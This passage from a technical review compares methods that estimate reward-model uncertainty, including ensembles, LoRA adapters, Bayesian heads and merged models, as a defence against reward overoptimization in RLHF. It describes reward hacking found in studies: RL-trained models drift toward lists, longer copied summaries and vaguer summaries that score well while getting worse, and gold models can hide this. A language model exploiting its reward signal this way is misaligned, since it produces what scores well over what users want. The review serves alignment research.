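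AdvPO, which used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, was compared with a LoRA ensemble of five and a full ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models. Both ensembles penalized each response separately. GPT-4 and human annotators, rather than a gold model, judged the responses. The table also includes a simpler method that subtracts U from each response's reward.

| Comparison | Dataset | Win | Tie | Loss |
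|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPO against LoRA ensemble | Dialogue | 65.5% | 15.5% | 19.0% |
| AdvPO against LoRA ensemble | Summaries | 84.0% | 0% | 16.0% |
| AdvPO against full ensemble | Dialogue | 43.0% | 26.5% | 30.5% |
| AdvPO against full ensemble | Summaries | 77.0% | 3.0% | 20.0% |
| U penalty against full ensemble | Dialogue | 39.5% | 29.5% | 31.0% |
| U penalty against full ensemble | Summaries | 64.0% | 8.0% | 26.0% |

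AdvPO's objective also uses good reference responses, which gave it an extra advantage. On summaries, AdvPO with references beat AdvPO without them by 74% to 17%, so much of its lead there may come from the references. On dialogue, it won by only 36.5% to 30.5%, so the references probably don't explain its large lead over the LoRA ensemble. The simpler U penalty is a fairer test of the uncertainty estimate. It also beat the full ensemble, though that ensemble's members were less than half the size of the 7-billion-parameter model.

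Laplace-LoRA instead estimates uncertainty in the adapter's weights. After training one LoRA reward model, Yang and colleagues approximate the range of plausible adapter weights by a normal distribution centred on the trained values. The distribution is wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the loss. It gives every score a variance, which they use to penalize the reward. Under best-of-n, the penalized reward improved on a single reward model, and applying Laplace-LoRA to each member of an ensemble improved on the plain ensemble. The method may work better as an addition to an ensemble than as a replacement for one. Their plots don't compare a single Laplace-LoRA model directly with an ensemble.

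Another approach, WARM, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, merges several separately trained reward models into one by averaging their weights. The merged model's score only approximates the mean of the members' scores, whereas averaging the weights of linear heads on a shared backbone gives that mean exactly.

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) merges parts of a single network. It makes eight copies, called experts, of the feed-forward blocks in a transformer. One expert processes every token, and a small router chooses among the other seven. After training the network on preference data, Fu and Xue average the experts into one ordinary reward model, using averaging weights partly learned from 1,000 comparisons.

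In the October 2026 version of their paper, Fu and Xue compare UMM-RM with full ensembles of four 1.1-billion-parameter models and with WARM. They cite linear-layer and LoRA-based ensembles but don't test them. When the router used four or six experts per token, UMM-RM generally reached higher gold scores under PPO than WARM or the ensembles, although its gold score also fell after peaking. It scored responses as fast as a single reward model, while the ensemble took 4.04 times as long.

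The win rates, with GPT-4.1 nano as judge, were closer. The six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons with the mean ensemble and lost 17.6%, while the four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The six-expert version won 28.3% and lost 11.5% against the minimum, and won 23.9% and lost 13.7% against the variance penalty. The mean was the hardest of the three rules to beat, which is more consistent with Zhang and colleagues' failure to improve on it than with Coste and colleagues' results.

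For best-of-n, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, and the method subtracts this error from the reward. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy with this method kept improving as n grew, but with the reward model alone it eventually fell. The main experiments don't include an ensemble, so it is unclear which approach works better.

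### Limits of a gold reward model

When the gold model labels the training data, its preferences are correct by definition. If it overrates long answers, a learned reward model that does the same counts as accurate. Coste and colleagues' experiments therefore test whether ensembles correct errors that come from limited data, small models and random label noise. They can't test whether ensembles resist a bias that every member would learn from human preferences.

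Random flips also imitate human disagreement only crudely, because people disagree more on some prompts than on others, and often for consistent reasons. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that model judgements are more consistent than human ones and call for further tests in realistic settings.

Training on human labels and using the gold model only for scoring creates a different problem, because the reward and gold models may learn the same mistakes. Fu and Xue trained their gold model on the same preference data as the reward models it checked. For question answering, Zhai and colleagues checked a 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 3-billion-parameter gold model. They chose the smaller model because it was trained on more data, but it may miss errors that a larger one would catch. Ahmed and colleagues' gold and learned models are both OPT models, so they may share weaknesses from pretraining.

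Strong optimization makes shared errors more serious because it produces text unfamiliar to the gold model too. If both models overrate that text, the gold score keeps rising and the overoptimization stays hidden. Yu and colleagues avoid this by checking final answers against known solutions, but that works only for questions with a definite answer.

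## Whether ensemble members differ enough for their disagreement to mean anything

The minimum, the LCB and the variance penalty all lower the scores of responses on which ensemble members disagree. If the members have learned nearly the same function, these rules do little more than a single reward model would. Researchers can check this by comparing the members' scores, without training a language model against them.

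### Why heads on one backbone tend to agree

Suppose a developer freezes the backbone and trains only linear heads. For comparison i, let dᵢ be the backbone's vector for the preferred response minus its vector for the rejected one. With the usual penalty on large weights, each head w minimizes

L(w) = (1/n) Σ −log σ(w·dᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The second derivatives of this loss form the matrix

H = (1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)dᵢdᵢᵀ + λI,

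where pᵢ = σ(w·dᵢ) is the probability that the head assigns to the annotator's choice. The sum never curves downward in any direction, and λI adds upward curvature in all of them. The loss is therefore strictly convex, like a bowl with one lowest point. Heads trained to convergence on the same comparisons end up with the same weights wherever they started, so ten of them are worth no more than one.

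Without the penalty, some differences between heads can survive training. Each gradient step is a weighted sum of the vectors dᵢ, so training never changes the part of a head's starting weights that is perpendicular to all of them. The heads then agree on the training comparisons but can disagree about a response with unfamiliar features, where disagreement is most useful. But with tens of thousands of comparisons and only a few thousand dimensions, training probably leaves few directions completely untouched.

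Classifier heads on a frozen backbone can also learn similar functions even when their weights differ, according to *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), a study of models for satellite images. The paper proposes an extra training term that encourages the heads to behave differently on inputs unlike the training data.

Developers of reward models can keep ensemble members different in several other ways. One is to train the backbone along with the heads, as in Zhang and colleagues' linear-layer ensemble, and stop early. Joint training makes the overall problem non-convex, but at any moment all the heads still receive the same vectors and learn from the same labels, so they probably stay different mainly because training ends before they converge. Another way is to train each head on a different sample of the comparisons. Each head's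 loss then has its own minimum, but each head is trained on fewer distinct examples.

A third option, which *RewardUQ* includes in its training loss, is to pull each head towards its own random starting point w₀ instead of towards zero. To see the effect, take a single direction in which the preference loss has curvature h and its minimum at w*. Adding the penalty (λ/2)(w − w₀)² moves the solution to

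w = (hw* + λw₀)/(h + λ).

The gap between two heads shrinks to λ/(h + λ) of its starting size. Only 1% of the gap remains if the data constrain this direction strongly, with h = 99λ, but all of it remains if they do not constrain it at all, with h = 0. The heads therefore differ mainly where data are scarce. The heads in *RewardUQ* are small neural networks, so the formula is only a guide to their behaviour, but the hyperparameter search selected a positive weight for this pull with eight of ten backbones.

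Fixed random networks can also help ensemble members differ. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao and colleagues pair each trainable head with a small, fixed random network and add the two outputs. Each head learns to cancel its random network's output on familiar inputs but gets no such training on unfamiliar ones, so there the random networks make the members disagree.

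The convexity argument doesn't apply to separate LoRA adapters, because they change the vectors that reach the heads. Ensemble members can therefore learn different solutions, but they won't necessarily do so. Zhai and colleagues found that ordinary adapters were too similar and added a loss term to make them differ more.

### Disagreement that means nothing

Members can also give different scores without disagreeing about which response is better, because adding a constant to all of one member's scores for a prompt doesn't change the preference loss. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so subtracting each member's overall average score doesn't fully remove it.

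Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, deal with this by adding a centring term to the loss for each comparison:

η(r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))²,

where η is a small weight, 0.01 in their preference experiments. The term is zero when the two rewards are equally far above and below zero, so it fixes the constant without affecting the gap between them. Perfect centring would turn scores of 2 and 1 into 0.5 and −0.5, and would do the same to scores of 12 and 11. In practice a small η only pulls the scores towards this position. Reward models trained on ratings of individual responses don't need the term, because the ratings themselves fix the constant.

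Another way to avoid the problem is to measure disagreement about the difference between two rewards, because any constant added to both cancels. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan did this for ten linear heads on a frozen Gemma-2B backbone, using four sets of comparisons from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. The variance of individual rewards averaged more than 4 on each set, a standard deviation of about two points. The differences between rewards also varied substantially across heads, so constants don't fully explain the disagreement.

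Much of the disagreement between the heads could be left over from their random starting weights, although Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the heads had learned different preferences. They trained the heads for only half an epoch, or 2,060 steps, with a learning rate that started at 10⁻⁵ and decayed. Their optimizer, AdamW, changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so each weight probably moved by no more than about 0.01 in total. Weights in a new linear layer typically start at around 0.02 in size. Heads with purely random weights disagree in proportion to the length of the backbone's vector, whether or not the response is familiar.

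### Whether disagreement predicts error

Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving ran an early test of reward model ensembles for summarization in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), with discouraging results. According to Ahmed and colleagues, ensembling improved calibration, but the members' disagreement was only weakly related to the ensemble's errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Later accounts of the design differ. Ahmed and colleagues describe a shared backbone with different linear heads, whereas *RewardUQ* lists the study among ensembles of separately trained models with resampled data. If the members were separate, the result is more worrying for shared backbones, which have even fewer sources of variety.

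Ahmed and colleagues reply that the task may explain the weak link. Their data, from AlpacaFarm, contain more open-ended questions than a summarization dataset. They suggest that more of a reward model's errors on such data come from lack of knowledge, which an ensemble can detect. They plotted the calibration of their linear heads and found that the minimum across heads captured uncertainty best. When the minimum gave a preference a high probability, the preference was correct even more often than that probability implied.

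This only partly answers Gleave and Irving, who had also found good calibration. A reward model that is 70% confident about every comparison and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no guide to which comparisons it gets wrong. Taking the lowest of several probabilities also lowers confidence by construction, so some of the underconfidence that Ahmed and colleagues saw would appear even if the heads differed only at random. A more direct test would be to check whether accuracy falls as the heads disagree more.

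Banerjee and colleagues tested using the disagreement among their reward heads in PPO. They trained GPT-2 in 160 runs, half with an ordinary KL penalty and half with each response's penalty multiplied by the variance of its ten scores. A larger reward model, built on Llama 3 8B, supplied the true reward. The average true reward was statistically the same, 0.31 with the ordinary penalty and 0.34 with the weighted one, but it varied much less across the weighted runs. Only 5% of the weighted runs did worse than the original GPT-2, compared with 29% of the ordinary runs.

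The weighted penalty may have helped simply by being stronger. The ordinary penalty has a weight of 1 in the paper's algorithm, and the heads' variance averaged more than 4 on RewardBench. If the variance was similar on GPT-2's responses, the penalty in the weighted runs was about four times as strong, which would have kept the model closer to the original even if the disagreement carried no information. Runs with a constant penalty of the same average strength would separate the effect of a stronger penalty from the effect of weighting by disagreement.

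### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much variety comes from different stages of training. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then finetuned each model five times on each of three tasks, with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), replying helpfully in a dialogue, and summarizing news articles faithfully.

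The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out data. At 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when one of them was used to select responses. When one reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, the score increase under reward models from the same pretraining run was 89% of the increase under the selecting model. Under reward models from other pretraining runs, it was 76%. Two reward models picked the same summary 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% of the time if they did not.

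The extra variety made ensembles more effective. The table shows how often responses chosen by best-of-n beat those of the starting language model, as judged by a larger T5 reward model. The reward models used for selection had 3 billion parameters, and each ensemble combined five of them with the mean rule.

| Reward model | TL;DR, n = 64 | Dialogue, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% | 77.9% |
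| Ensemble, different finetuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Ensemble, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Varying only the finetuning seed gave less than half of the available gain on TL;DR and about 70% of it on dialogue. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on that data. PaLM 2 also rated both kinds of ensemble above a single reward model. It rated ensembles with different pretraining seeds significantly higher than those with only different finetuning seeds on TL;DR, but the difference was not significant on dialogue. Conservative rules rarely beat the mean, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results for the LCB.

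Pretraining ensemble members with different seeds also delayed overoptimization in reinforcement learning. With 770-million-parameter reward models on TL;DR, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the judge's average reward from 1.51 to 1.43 for a single reward model and from 1.66 to 1.56 for an ensemble with different finetuning seeds. The average rose from 1.85 to 2.04 for an ensemble with different pretraining seeds. With the smallest reward models, the average fell in all three cases.

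Even the most varied ensembles failed to prevent some kinds of reward hacking. In the dialogue task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, about half of the language model's answers were lists. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original post. Training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter and removed many of their numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Training against individual members produced the same changes.

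Penalizing disagreement can't correct an error that every member makes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but underestimate it far from that data. Reinforcement learning can push responses into regions where all members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested neither linear heads on a shared backbone nor LoRA adapters, so applying their results to these designs is an inference. Members of these ensembles share a pretraining run, as do full models that differ only in finetuning seed, but they also share much or all of the finetuned backbone. They should therefore be at least as likely as those full models to miss the same errors. Replacing an ordinary full ensemble with adapters may still lose little variety, because the full ensemble also starts from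 a single pretrained model. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that the two did about equally well under best-of-n. Developers who want more variety could build each member on a different publicly available model, but they would then have to store several backbones again.

### Frozen heads compared with adapters

*RewardUQ* mainly compares 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen backbone, eight LoRA adapters of rank 16, and a single Bayesian linear head. The Bayesian head's uncertainty is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H is a simplified version of the second-derivative matrix for a linear head, so it works much like AdvPO's estimate.

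The researchers built these methods on two families of backbone. Qwen3 models are general-purpose language models, while Skywork-Reward-V2 models are Qwen3 models already finetuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers trained each method further on one of three preference datasets, then used it to score the comparisons in RewardBench.

To judge the uncertainty estimates, the researchers put an interval around each reward. They count a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. Let a be the share of all comparisons on which the reward model is right, c the share on which it is confident and right, and e the share on which it is confident and wrong. The ranking score is

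c/(a + 0.2(1 − a)) − e/((1 − a) + 0.2a).

For example, a reward model that is right on 80% of comparisons, with c = 40% and e = 2%, scores 0.42. If e rises to 10%, the score falls to 0.20 even though accuracy hasn't changed.

The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but trailed the neural-network heads when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. Both frozen-backbone methods did well on Skywork backbones but trailed the LoRA ensemble on generic Qwen3 ones. LoRA adapters can adjust a backbone that was never trained to predict rewards, whereas the heads can only use its output vectors as they are. The LoRA runs went no higher than 4 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether LoRA keeps its advantage on larger generic backbones.

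The Bayesian head's results also suggest that a developer with a frozen, reward-tuned backbone may not need an ensemble, since one head with a formula for its uncertainty often did better than 20 heads. Zhang and colleagues didn't start with such a backbone, although their first training stage supplied some of the reward tuning that the Skywork models already had. *RewardUQ* doesn't test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better language models after reinforcement learning.

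### Recent uses of several heads

Disagreement can also help developers decide which responses to label. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, then used small neural-network heads on a frozen backbone to choose two answers for a judge to compare. They retrained the reward model after each batch of labels. The resulting datasets matched or beat those from standard methods with as little as one-sixth of the labels.

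Disagreement alone doesn't explain this success. The two best selection methods chose pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, using the heads' uncertainty to determine which gaps were plausible. They outperformed a method that chose the most uncertain pair. A misleading uncertainty estimate also does less harm here than in reinforcement learning, because it wastes a label but the judge still decides which answer is better.

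Qiao and colleagues' process reward model is stronger evidence that differences between heads can improve the reward itself. A process reward model estimates the probability that a partly finished solution will lead to a correct answer. In theirs, a small extra network gives more weight to the heads it predicts will be reliable on the current problem, and a second adjustment shifts weight towards heads with lower scores.

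This reduced the average gap between predicted and observed success rates from 0.257 for a standard process reward model to 0.186 on four benchmarks of questions about images, many of them mathematical. Using the reward model to select the best of 16 solutions gave an average accuracy of 56.5%, compared with 55.0% for the standard model and 54.3% for taking the most common answer.

If all the heads gave the same score, changing their weights would have no effect. Qiao and colleagues found that removing the reliability weighting lowered average best-of-16 accuracy by about 0.6 points, and removing the shift towards lower scores lowered it by about 0.8. Both changes reduced accuracy on all four benchmarks, so the heads probably differed in a useful way. However, the effects are small, and accuracy on a single benchmark typically varied by 0.5 to 1.1 points between training seeds. The heads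 were also trained on estimated success rates, which give them a fixed scale and a clearer target than human preferences between open-ended answers would.
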